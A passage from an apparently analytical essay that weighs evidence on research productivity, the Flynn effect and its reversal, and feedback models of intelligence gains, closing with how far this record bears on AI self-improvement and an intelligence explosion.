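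In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested this by examining separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They matched patents to Census Bureau records of all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending in their data tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat, the same divergence Bloom and colleagues had found.

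Contrary to this pattern, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. So did citations from other firms and the number of patents classed as breakthroughs. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 per cent obtained about 2.6 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 per cent more near the end. Patents per dollar fell among firms listed on the stock market, but these firms account for a shrinking share of patents. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs dropped from 73 to 12 per cent, so a study of traditional industrial firms would miss most of the recent breakthroughs.

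Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The slowdown came from other influences on firms' growth, which contributed less after 2002. A related essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

The findings seriously challenge the idea that researchers have less to discover, but patents are an imperfect count of discoveries. Firms may have become more eager to patent, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas and that the rest might be getting scarcer. The steady link between patents and sales is partly reassuring, since worthless patents should not predict growth. However, a firm can use a patent to win customers from its rivals, which raises its sales without adding to the nation's technology.

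Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity happened before the 1980s, when the patent records were only beginning, so they can't show what caused it. One explanation Fort and colleagues offer for the later slowdown is that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. If so, a typical idea is worth less to the economy than before, even though it is no harder to find.

The kind of progress that makes people more able matters for an intelligence explosion. If ability depends on income, through better food and longer schooling, ideas that don't produce economic growth don't make the next generation of researchers more able. If ability depends on knowledge itself, such as knowing that babies need iodine, a country could keep improving its researchers even while its economy grew slowly.

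## The levelling off and reversal of test scores

Gains in average test scores slowed in several rich countries towards the end of the twentieth century, and in some of them young people then began to score lower than their elders had at the same age. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. A fall could mean that people had become less able, that the mix of people taking the tests had changed, or that the tests had become outdated.

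### Brothers in Norway

Two common explanations concern test-takers' families. One is Woodley's genetic thesis that less able parents have more children. The other is immigration from countries with poorer schooling.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg, in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), compared brothers to test explanations for the rise and fall in scores. They linked the draft-board scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 to registers of their parents and siblings. The average score of first-born sons rose up to the 1975 birth year and then fell.

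Suppose half the boys born in 1975 come from families whose sons average 105, and half from families whose sons average 95. If the lower-scoring families have two-thirds of the boys born in 1985, the overall average drops from 100 to 98.3, but within each family a boy born in 1985 still does as well as his brother born in 1975. Immigration also changes the overall average without changing the difference between brothers in the families already there. If schools get worse, younger brothers score lower than older ones. Genes can't produce that pattern, because full brothers inherit their genes from the same parents and a boy doesn't get a worse selection for being born later.

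Younger brothers tend to score a little lower than older ones in any period, so the researchers had to separate the effect of birth order from that of birth date. They could do this because the effect of being the second son should be about the same whether the brothers are two or eight years apart, while the effect of a trend over time grows with the gap.

*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) describes two versions of the analysis. The first used all the available scores and showed the rise, the turn around 1975 and the fall, but the fall was substantially smaller than the one between families. The second used families whose first two children were boys, and also corrected for three things: the tendency of a very high scorer's brother to score closer to average, changes over time in the birth-order gap, and missing scores. The last correction was needed because towards the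 end of the period more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. With these corrections, the trend between brothers matched the trend between families completely.

It is fairly certain that scores fell between brothers, but the claim that this accounts for the entire decline depends on the corrections. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also checked the genetic thesis and found that less able men had been having fewer children than other men, rather than more.

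The comparison does not rule out causes that changed over time and affected younger brothers differently from older ones, such as schools, diet, entertainment and attitudes to the test. Even immigration could have had an indirect effect, for example by changing the classrooms younger brothers sat in.

Comparing brothers does not show that ability fell either. If a word is going out of use, the younger brother is less likely to know it, and the failure of measurement invariance that Nordmo and colleagues found affects brothers as much as unrelated people. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) reports that the Norwegian arithmetic test became multiple-choice in the 1990s, close to the turning point. That should have raised scores by making guessing easier, so it is an unlikely cause of the fall. The paper also reports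 a possible ceiling effect in the matrices test, which measures poorly at the upper end, so the steady matrices scores after 1993 may partly reflect a shortage of hard questions.

### Danish and Finnish conscripts

Hegelund and colleagues followed 1,556,770 Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, and set the average score for those born in 1940 at 100. Average scores rose by 3.8 points across birth years in the 1940s, 2.5 in the 1950s, 1.3 in the 1960s and 0.3 in the 1970s. They peaked at 108.9 for men born in 1980, then fell by 0.6 points across birth years in the 1980s and 1.3 in the 1990s.

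The researchers had complete scores only for men born in 1940–58 and 1987–2000, and fitted a smooth curve to estimate the years between, so the exact peak year depends on that curve. It is probably about right, though, because Teasdale and Owen's earlier figures peaked among men tested in 1998, when those born in 1980 turned 18.

About half of the two-point loss since then may have come from a change in how men took the test. Scores fell by one point between the men born in 1991 and those born in 1992, when the draft board replaced its paper booklet with a computer, and then stayed level. A rise in exemptions may have hidden a further loss. Among men born in 1987, 13 per cent were exempt from the examination, usually on health grounds, compared with about 20 per cent in the youngest cohorts. Exempt men tend to have disadvantages associated with low scores, so leaving them out raises the average.

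According to The Psychologist, Teasdale and Owen suspected that Danish schools were placing less emphasis on abstract reasoning or on speed, and mentioned immigration as another possible cause. Teasdale later worked on a study of all the men tested between 2006 and 2019. Hegelund and colleagues summarise it as finding that neither immigration nor genetic selection seemed to have contributed to the decline in those years, and that the most important factors were the new test format and changes in which men were tested.

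Finnish scores fell without any change in the test's format. Finland last revised its test in 1981 and still gives it on paper. Dutton and Lynn (2013), in *A negative Flynn effect in Finland, 1997–2009*, reported the average scores of about 25,000 conscripts a year on tests of shapes, numbers and words. Scores rose by 4.0 points a decade from 1988 to 1997 and then fell by 2.0 points a decade, with declines on all three tests. (The paper later drew criticism for using another researcher's unpublished results without credit, but the scores are not in dispute.) Norway's decline also began long before its test moved to computers in 2011. The move to computers may therefore have exaggerated the Danish fall, but it did not cause the Nordic reversal as a whole.

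### German and Austrian reasoning tests

Scores on matrices and similar puzzles rose the most in the twentieth century, so a fall in them is more surprising than a fall in vocabulary or arithmetic scores. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 19,474 German pupils aged about 15 or 16. The pupils had 14 minutes to solve 16 puzzles. Each puzzle showed a sequence of three geometric figures, and pupils had to choose the next two. Between 2012 and 2022, scores fell at a rate of 4.68 to 5.17 IQ points a decade, depending on the method of calculation.

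The researchers checked for measurement invariance across the three test years, and the scores passed even the strict version. They concluded that ability itself had declined. However, between 73 and 87 per cent of the fall came between 2012 and 2018, when testing moved from paper to computer. The check can detect a change that makes some puzzles harder relative to others, but if a screen makes every puzzle harder by about the same amount, the results look just like a fall in ability. Between 2018 and 2022, when both groups used computers, scores fell by only about one point.

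Other evidence suggests that the format matters. *Three Studies on Learning to Learn in Finland* (Vainikainen and Hautamäki, 2022) reports that when Finnish 15-year-olds took a reasoning test in 2001, those who used paper did better than those who used computers. Part of the German fall may well be real, but 4.68 points a decade probably overstates the decline in reasoning.

In Austria, whether scores rose or fell depends on the ability tested. Sandra Oberleiter and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis that found gains in verbal knowledge and learning efficiency, losses in working memory and spatial orientation, and no change in processing speed. Later studies by Jakob Pietschnig, Oberleiter and their colleagues found that gains continued on some tests, and that attention showed only small, mixed changes between 2000 and 2025.

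### American adults

The United States has no draft board that tests everyone. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, used answers from 394,378 American adults who took a free online personality survey with reasoning questions between 2006 and 2018. They compared people of the same age in different years. The table shows their average results for people aged 18 to 60, converted to IQ points per decade.

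| Ability | Years | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | 2006–2018 | −1.4 |
| Continuing letter and number series | 2006–2018 | −1.8 |
| Continuing letter and number series, with one extra question | 2011–2018 | 0.0 |
| Verbal reasoning | 2006–2018 | +0.3 |
| Rotating three-dimensional objects in the mind | 2011–2018 | +4.5 |

Losses were largest among people aged 18 to 22. From 2011, when the rotation data begin, rotation scores rose faster than IQ had risen over most of the twentieth century. But series scores were flat from 2011 onwards, so part of the contrast between the abilities comes from comparing different periods.

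The survey relied on volunteers, and those who found an online personality test in 2006 may have differed from those who found one in 2018. The losses also appeared among people with the same level of education, but this doesn't rule out a change in who took the survey. When more people go to university, each level of education takes in people who would once have stopped at the level below. In Northwestern University's *Americans’ IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), Elizabeth Dworak said that people might be getting worse at taking such tests, or might lose interest in puzzles that seem unrelated to personality. But a general loss of interest, or a less able group of volunteers, should have lowered the rotation scores as well.

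Platt, Keyes and colleagues found that American adolescents' scores on a nonverbal test did not change overall between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. According to Dworak and colleagues' summary of the results, the most able gained about 2.5 points a decade and the least able lost about 3.5. In Denmark, by contrast, the least able had been catching up.

### School achievement

Scores on school tests have fallen more recently and more steeply. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests how well 15-year-olds can apply their knowledge of reading, mathematics and science. OECD (2026) reports the results of the 2025 round, which involved 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies. Average reading scores in OECD countries had fallen by 28 points since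 2015, or about a year and a half of learning, and mathematics scores by 22 points, or just over a year. Both averages were the lowest PISA had recorded. In countries outside the OECD, reading fell by 16 points and mathematics by 8.

Science scores fell less. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that they dropped by 7 points in OECD countries over the decade and were stable after 2022. Science scores rose in 11 countries and economies, including Türkiye, Lithuania and Uruguay.

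PISA scores are not intelligence scores, because they depend on what pupils have been taught. A pupil who has never learned to calculate percentages will fail a question about them however well he reasons, and a school system can lower its mathematics results by teaching less mathematics. The PISA decline also came later than the decline in conscript scores. Norwegian and Danish conscript scores began to fall among men born after about 1975 and 1980, whereas the PISA decline since 2015 compares pupils born around 1999 with pupils born around 2009, so whatever lowered reading scores in the past decade can't have lowered the scores of conscripts in the 1990s.

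In Germany the two kinds of test do overlap, because pupils took the figural reasoning test as part of PISA. DW's *PISA test reveals alarming drop in reading and math skills* (2026) reports that Germany's 2025 PISA results were its worst so far. Less effort on the day would lower both scores, so their agreement is not independent evidence that reasoning has declined.

### Exhausted gains, changed lessons and screens

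Flynn and Michael Shayer reviewed trends in countries from Scandinavia to South Korea in *IQ decline and Piaget* (2018). In a passage that Vainikainen and Hautamäki quote, Flynn and Shayer suggest that the causes of the earlier gains in Scandinavia "may have exhausted their potency." Good schools had reached every social class, the welfare state had softened class differences, and employers could not keep creating mentally demanding office jobs forever.

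The Danish figures fit this account well. Between the men born in 1940 and those born in 1980, average height rose from 175 to 180 centimetres and the median length of education from 9 to 11 years, while each decade's gain in scores was smaller than the one before. Hegelund and colleagues suggest that better food had already had most of its effect by the end of the period. They also cite their own earlier finding that the benefit of education starts to decline after upper secondary school. Across birth years, average scores correlated with average education at 0.99 and with average height at 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any two things that rose steadily over the same forty years will correlate strongly.

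Scores may have stopped rising because the causes of the rise were exhausted, but that doesn't explain why scores then fell. Something else must have lowered them, though it could have been small, since feedback of the kind Flynn modelled with the economist William Dickens could magnify such a cause in either direction.

Changes in what schools teach could plausibly explain the decline in Norway, where scores fell in vocabulary and arithmetic and calculators had made hand calculation less useful. This explanation is less convincing in Finland, where scores also fell on a test of shapes. Teasdale and Owen suggested that Danish schools had stopped emphasising abstract reasoning, which would also explain a fall in scores on shapes, but they offered this only as a guess.

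Lower effort may also explain some of the decline, but probably not all of it. Vainikainen and Hautamäki gave Finnish 15-year-olds the same questions in the same schools in 2001, 2012 and 2017. Performance dropped sharply between 2001 and 2012, then levelled off. Attitudes to learning worsened during the drop, which led the researchers to suspect that pupils were making less effort on a test that didn't count towards anything. But attitudes had nearly returned to their 2001 level by 2017, so performance should have recovered too if low effort had caused the whole drop. Among Danish conscripts, Wahlkrantz and Melin report that less motivated men scored higher than more motivated ones, so reluctance to serve doesn't seem to lower scores.

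Screens and phones are a better-supported explanation for falling school results than for falling IQ scores. In the 2025 PISA round, 28 per cent of pupils in OECD countries said that digital devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons, and pupils with distracted classmates did worse. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* also reports that "hasty reading", in which pupils read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9 per cent. These findings fit the idea that pupils concentrate less, but they don't establish the cause, since badly run classrooms may have both more distraction and worse teaching. In Norway, men's IQ scores began to fall with those tested in the mid-1990s, when hardly any teenager had a mobile phone.

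### Specialisation and weaker correlations

Several recent studies show some abilities rising while others fall. Oberleiter and colleagues think this may be because the correlations between different mental tests are weakening. If people specialise more, someone who becomes very good at one kind of task spends less time on the others, and a person's score on one test predicts their scores on the rest less well. The general factor then accounts for less of the difference between people, and average scores on separate abilities can more easily change in different directions. An IQ test of tasks that people have stopped practising would show a decline even if they had improved at whatever they practised instead.

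As support, Oberleiter and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pietschnig and others that found tentative signs of a weakening general factor in achievement tests. They also interpret the fall in their own German scores as tentative evidence, but those scores come from a single test of figural reasoning, which can't show whether the correlations between tests have changed. A 2025 study of Austrian pilots looked for weaker correlations and did not find them. Pilots are a selected group who all need a similar range of skills, so specialisation might be slow to appear among them, but the result is still a reason not to treat the hypothesis as established.

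Even where correlations between tests have weakened, specialisation may not be the reason. Some of the correlation comes from people who do badly on every test, perhaps because of poor schooling or childhood illness, and it weakens when those people catch up. This may have happened in Denmark, where the standard deviation of scores fell from 15 among men born in 1940 to 10 among men born in 2000.

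The cause of the decline matters for research. If scores fell because people specialised, a generation with a lower average IQ could still contain better chemists and programmers than the one before. A general loss of reasoning ability would probably make its chemists and programmers worse.

### Plateaus and ceilings

A plateau in test scores doesn't show that people have become about as intelligent as they can be, because scores would also level off after any single improvement had reached everyone. Suppose that a country extends schooling from eight years to twelve, that the change takes forty years to reach every child, and that each extra year of school adds two points. Average scores will rise by two points a decade for forty years and then stop, because there are no more children left to reach. They would start rising again if the country found another way to improve children's abilities.

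The slowing of the Danish gains fits both accounts, because a true ceiling could produce the same curve. Other findings fit a ceiling less well. A population that had reached its limit should stay there, but Norwegian men scored lower than their older brothers. Rotation scores were still rising in the United States after 2011, as were some scores in Austria, so at least those abilities had room to improve.

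The best evidence for a ceiling is that Danish scores became lopsided as they rose, with most men bunched fairly high and a tail of low scorers. This could happen if many men were approaching a limit, or if better schools had lifted most of the weakest pupils and missed a few. Teasdale and Owen's figures suggest that the bunching did not occur just because the test had too few hard questions. Danish boys born in 2000 grew up with the food and schooling that had been spreading since 1940, and their flat scores suggest that more of the same would add little, though they don't show what a different kind of improvement could do.

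## Whether gains in ability led to further gains

An intelligence explosion requires that gains in ability cause further gains. That could happen if abler people make their surroundings more demanding, if they raise abler children, or if the wealth from their discoveries pays for better schools, food and medicine. If any of these effects had been strong, test scores should have kept rising for some time after schooling and better diets had reached everyone.

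### The Dickens–Flynn model

The best-known theory of how gains in ability cause further gains was proposed to resolve a puzzle about genes. Studies of relatives, including identical twins raised apart, attribute about 75 per cent of the differences in adult IQ to genes, which seems to leave little room for environmental effects. Yet scores rose by 9 to 20 points in a generation, far too fast for genes to be the cause. On Jensen's reading of the twin studies, the environment could explain this rise only if the new generation's surroundings were in the top 0.1 per cent of the old generation's.

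The economist William Dickens proposed a solution, which *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Dickens and Flynn, 2001) explains using basketball. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average plays a little better, so she enjoys the game more, practises more and may get onto a team with a coach. A small genetic advantage grows into a large difference in skill. Twin studies count the effects of this practice and coaching as genetic, because identical twins raised apart tend to end up with similar amounts of both. Most environmental advantages are too brief to grow like this, but one that lasts a whole generation can.

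Flynn and Dickens add a "social multiplier", which spreads gains from one person to another. After television made basketball popular, a few players learned to shoot with either hand and others copied them. To stand out, players then had to learn to pass with either hand, which raised the standard again. They think reasoning improved in the same way, as employers, friends and families came to expect more of one another.

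Dickens (2007), in *What is g?*, sets out the equations for several abilities at once. For a single ability they reduce to two lines, with everything measured from the population average:

ability = a × genes + v × surroundings

surroundings = b × ability + w × outside influences

Substituting the second into the first gives:

ability = (a × genes + v × w × outside influences) ÷ (1 − v × b)

The product v × b is the feedback strength of this loop. As an illustration, suppose it is 0.8 and an outside change adds 4 points before any feedback. Those 4 points improve people's surroundings enough to add 3.2 more, which add another 2.56, and so on to a total of 20. Flynn and Dickens calculate that plausible outside changes could raise scores by 20 points in one generation.

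Scores settle at the new level only because v × b is below one. This follows from Dickens's assumption that the equations have a finite solution, so the model can't be evidence that feedback is too weak for an explosion. If the outside advantage goes away, the feedback works in reverse and scores fall back.

The model doesn't specify the outside causes. Flynn and Dickens tentatively suggest schooling, nutrition and disease control up to about 1950. For the later gains they suggest smaller families, jobs that call for more initiative, and more demanding leisure.

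Dickens also uses the model to explain why the gains needn't be gains in g, the general factor. People who are good at any mental skill tend to end up in demanding environments, where they practise all the others, so a general factor appears even if the skills have no common cause in the brain. If basketball games became twice as long, players would train mostly for endurance, which would improve far more than their shooting. These gains would not follow the general factor, but the players would still be better at the longer game.

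### Objections to the model

The psychologist John Loehlin complained that the model's equations leave out memory. His example, reported in *Researchers* (Viadero 2002, Education Week), was a child who learns to ride a bicycle at 5 and doesn't touch one again until 20. Under the model, the 20-year-old would have to learn from scratch. Dickens answered that the model was deliberately simple and that more detail would not change its behaviour much.

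Memory could matter a great deal because whatever people retain without further practice adds to the feedback. If 0.8 of each gain comes back through people's surroundings and they also retain 0.3 of it, the total is 1.1 and ability grows without limit. Nobody's IQ does that, so either retention or feedback must be weaker. Dickens and Flynn replied that IQ does not persist strongly enough to cause the problem.

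Rowe and Rodgers (2002), in *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means*, objected that models of this kind typically imply large changes in the spread of scores, but average scores rose historically without such changes. The objection is strongest if feedback became more powerful over the century, since that would magnify the differences between people. If the feedback stayed the same and an outside cause lifted everyone equally, the average would rise without changing the spread. Dickens and Flynn replied similarly that the link between IQ and surroundings had not grown much.

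Michael Mingroni, who thinks the Flynn effect came from marriage between previously separate populations, objected that the social multiplier is circular, too vague to measure, and unable to predict whether IQ will rise or fall. In *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*, Dickens (2009) replied that scientists routinely solve equations in which two things cause each other, and that economists already estimate how much people's peers affect them. He agreed that the multiplier has no direction of its own, because it only enlarges whatever change sets it off. His reply answers the charge of circularity well, but it leaves unknown the size of the multiplier, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

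Preschool programmes provide some evidence on how large any further gains were. The psychologist John Protzko pooled 39 randomised trials of attempts to raise children's intelligence and found that the gains faded after the programmes ended. He argues in UC Santa Barbara's *The Fadeout Effect* that models in which intelligence and surroundings affect each other predict no such fading, because cleverer children should go on to choose more stimulating surroundings. He prefers a one-way model, described in UC Santa Barbara's *Nature Versus Nurture*, in which intelligence rises to meet new demands and falls back when they stop.

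Dickens's equations predict that gains will fade if the feedback strength is below one. At 0.8, a gain of 10 points shrinks to 8, then 6.4, and so on toward zero. Protzko's trials therefore can't refute the model, but they are good evidence against feedback of one or more in children, since the gain from a single good year at preschool would then last for life. They provide little evidence about the social multiplier, because a programme for a few dozen children hardly changes the average ability of the people those children meet.

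The psychologist Robert Sternberg told Viadero that the theory was "as good an explanation as any" but that there was little basis for choosing among the many explanations. Two decades later, Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues (2023) wrote in *It Runs in the Family* that there was still no consensus, though they cited a meta-analysis that found the social multiplier was among the best-supported explanations.

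### From parents to children

Gains could also pass down through families. Let k be the number of points that children gain for each point their parents' generation gained. The table shows the effect of a 10-point improvement. In the first and third columns of figures, the improvement affects only one generation, as an unusually good set of teachers might. In the second, it is permanent and lifts every generation.

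| Generation | One-off gain, k = 0.3 | Lasting improvement, k = 0.3 | One-off gain, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Children | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Grandchildren | 0.9 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| Eventually | 0 | 14.3 | No limit |

At k = 1, a one-off gain would last for ever without growing. Below 1, the family can enlarge a gain but can't sustain it without outside help.

To estimate k, it helps to look at what happens to children when their parents get more schooling for reasons unrelated to the parents' ability. The resemblance between parents and children isn't enough, because parents also pass on genes and money. Black, Devereux and Salvanes, in *Why the Apple Doesn't Fall Far* (2005), used the Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. They linked parents born between 1947 and 1958 to their children, who were aged 25 to 35 in 2000, and compared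 families according to whether the reform had reached the parent's municipality in time.

In the whole sample, each extra year of a parent's schooling was associated with 0.20 to 0.25 of a year more for the child. To isolate the effect of the reform, the economists focused on parents with no more than nine years of schooling. The reform had kept these parents in school about three-quarters of a year longer.

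| Link | Extra schooling for the child per extra year for the parent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mother to all children | 0.12 years | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Mother to son | 0.18 years | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Mother to daughter | 0.07 years | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| Father to all children | 0.04 years | −0.08 to 0.16 |

Adding the figures for mothers and fathers suggests that an extra year of schooling for both parents gives the child about 0.16 of a year more. Even the top ends of the two ranges add up to less than 0.4. The reform also improved school quality, so Black and colleagues think they probably overestimated the effect of the extra years. When they left out teenage parents, the mothers' figure fell to 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

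These figures are in years of schooling, not IQ points. If a year at school adds the same number of points in both generations, k is also about 0.16. It could be higher, because a better-educated mother may teach her child more at home even if the child doesn't stay at school longer. Black and colleagues also warn that the reform changed only the bottom of the educational range, and that parents might have passed on extra higher education more successfully. In Finland, parents who took master's degrees because they lived near a university had children who were more likely to become inventors, which supports that possibility.

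Studies using other methods differ on which parent's schooling matters. In a study of identical twins, the sister with more schooling did not have better-educated children, but among twin brothers the father's schooling did seem to help. A reanalysis found the results sensitive to how the researchers had coded the data. A small study of adopted children also found an effect of fathers' schooling but not of mothers'. A study of a change in the British school-leaving age suggested a large effect of mothers' schooling and none of fathers', but it covered only children still living at home. Research using American schooling laws suggested that more education for either parent made a child less likely to repeat a grade.

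The evidence on whether parents drove the Flynn effect is also mixed. In Norway, the rise in conscripts' scores appeared between brothers, who share parents, so better-educated parents can't have been its main cause. Wänström and colleagues report that earlier work on an American survey found the effect mostly between families. In their own analysis, children did better in mathematics and reading in families where the first child was born later. Scientific American mentions a 2017 study by Joseph Rodgers and Patrick O'Keefe that identified highly educated mothers as a possible cause. But women who have children later or study for longer differ from other women in many ways, so these comparisons can't give a value for k.

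The Norwegian estimate captures little of any social multiplier, because the reform lengthened schooling for only about a tenth of parents. If all parents had gained schooling, their children would also have raised one another's standards. A multiplier of five, as in the earlier example, would raise the estimate from 0.16 to 0.8.

Danish draft-board scores provide a rough check, because they cover the whole country and so include any social multiplier. Scores rose by 2.5 points across birth years in the 1950s. Many of those men's sons were born in the 1980s, so scores should have risen across those years by about 2 points if k = 0.8, or by about 0.4 if k = 0.16. Instead, they fell by 0.6. A strong family effect could still have existed if something else pulled scores down by more than 2 points, but a weak effect would require an offset of only about 1 point.

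### Through technology

In the remaining route, which is the closest to Good's argument, abler people make discoveries that make the next generation abler. Flynn believed in a loop of this kind. In his account for Scientific American, industry created jobs for engineers and electricians, who needed more education, and education drove more innovation. He compared minds and culture to cars and roads, since better roads prompted engineers to design faster cars.

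Iodised salt shows that human ability can produce technology that raises ability further. Medical knowledge led to this cheap product, which raised American test scores by nearly 4 points on average. Technology can also lower ability, as leaded petrol did for Americans born in the late 1960s, who lost an estimated 5.9 points each. Flynn's analogy doesn't give the strength of this feedback loop. In the growth equation, that strength depends on ψ, the response of research ability to technology.

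Nobody has measured ψ, but an upper estimate is possible if technology gets the credit for the entire gain in ability. American technology roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s. Suppose that researchers' ability rose by 30 per cent over the same period. Then 3 to the power of ψ equals 1.3, and:

ψ = ln 1.3 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.24

In the worked growth example, where λ = 1 and β = 3, growth accelerates only if ψ exceeds 3. If ψ is 0.24, the feedback strength is 0.08. With the number of researchers growing by 3 per cent a year, this feedback raises long-run growth from 1 per cent to 1.09 per cent.

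The 30 per cent is an assumption. IQ tests can't replace it with a measurement because they only rank people, and the equation requires the number of 1930s researchers it would take to do the work of one from the 2000s. At 0.3 points a year, scores rose by about 21 points over those seventy years. If they rose only because people had more practice at puzzles, the gain might have added nothing to research. If every 15 points doubled a person's research output, the gain would have multiplied that output by 2.6.

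| Assumed research ability, 2000s compared with 1930s | ψ | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| × 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| × 27 | 3 | 1 |

Crediting technology with the whole gain overstates its effect, because some of the gain came from political decisions, such as Norway's decision to keep children at school for two more years. The calculation also leaves out part of the effect of late-century technology, which had not yet appeared by the 2000s because children who benefit from a discovery take decades to become researchers. But some of the ability that had appeared by then came from discoveries made before the 1930s, which partly offsets this omission.

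The choice of β matters more. Ekerdt and Wu correct for the recruitment of less able researchers. Their correction implies that discovery got harder only slightly faster than people got better at it, and makes the gap between β and ψ about 1 instead of 3.4. The feedback strength is then about 0.19 if ability rose by 30 per cent, and about 0.47 if it rose 2.6-fold.

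## How far the human record applies to AI

The evidence on people suggests that each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller further gain, and in most estimates a much smaller one. That evidence comes from societies improving their children's abilities through schools, food and medicine. A company that builds AI improves its systems by rewriting software, and the current system can help to write the next one. Sceptics see human history as a warning about how that process will go, while Yudkowsky thinks it has little bearing on AI.

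### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Chollet argued that if high intelligence gave people great power, those with very high IQs would already be solving the world's major problems. In a 2017 reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky answered that humans all occupy "one tiny little dot in the vastness of mind design space." Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky concluded that the range of human ability puts no limit on other minds, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't show that humans couldn't walk on the Moon. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch and after three days played far better than any human.

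The human cases support his claim that the range is narrow. The largest gains in test scores moved the average person from one part of the ordinary range to another. Among Olympiad competitors, the benefits of further ability showed no sign of running out at the top. But nothing in the twentieth century tested what a mind far outside the range could do, so we can't conclude from it that such a mind would find it easy to build a better one. Comparing people with chimpanzees shows that a large gain in ability can have enormous effects, but not how hard the next gain would be.

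Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another, so every newborn starts from scratch. The evidence for this is strong. In Norway, an extra year of schooling for both parents added only about 0.16 of a year to their child's schooling, and American inventors have been getting their first patents at later ages as the amount to learn has grown.

His third argument concerned the slow pace of recent science. He broadly accepted Chollet's claim that progress had been linear, but blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", which he would not expect to happen inside a single unified agent. (The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, rejected the claim itself. He thought science had been accelerating because scientists use each advance, such as computer simulation, to make others.)

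Yudkowsky offered no evidence for his claim about bureaucracies, and American data only partly support it. Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar of research rose but firms' growth did not, so something other than a shortage of ideas was holding firms back. But research productivity fell in chips, corn and drugs, so bad management could explain the decline only if it got worse in all three industries at once.

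### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may come to match human intelligence. He objects to the further claim that a system will then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He compares discovery to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first and the later ones are deeper and warier. For example, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

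Thorstad concedes that AI would handle a large stock of knowledge better than people do, which removes one cause of diminishing returns. But he argues that new ideas get harder to find as the easier ones are found, whether people or AI are looking. Even slowly diminishing returns would become a large obstacle over many rounds of improvement.

The American data support Thorstad's claim that research has diminishing returns, but less so his view of their size. He cites chips as a prime example, but the estimate of β for chips is only 0.2, meaning that each advance made the next only slightly harder. If chips had done their own research, with each doubling of density doubling the research effort, the feedback strength would have been λψ/β = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 (taking λ as 1). Diminishing returns compound over many rounds, but so do gains in the researcher's ability, and the outcome depends on which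 compounds faster. The figure of 5 is too high for AI because Bloom and colleagues' count of researchers includes spending on equipment, and better software doesn't supply more equipment.

His other main objection is bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. People have run into similar limits, as when Russian mathematicians displaced some American ones because the number of research posts had not grown.

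Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power applied to chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding rose exponentially, while measured performance rose linearly at best. This argument has the same weakness as Hanson's remark about the straight line of IQ scores, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means an expected score of ten to one anywhere on the scale, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially.

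### Size, speed, copying and direct change

The human gains were small. Scores rose by about 30 points in a century, and even on a generous assumption the underlying research ability rose 2.6-fold in seventy years. A comparable figure for AI is the amount of computation needed to train a system to a fixed standard. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better software cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is a gain in efficiency at a fixed level of ability, but AI systems have also become more able. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems could complete only seconds-long tasks in 2023, whereas the best now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours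 or days.

AI generations are also much shorter than human ones. Feedback through people can go through only about four rounds in a century. Training a leading AI system takes three months or more. If a new generation arrived every six months, four rounds would take two years. An acceleration too slow to detect in a century of human history could then be obvious within a few years.

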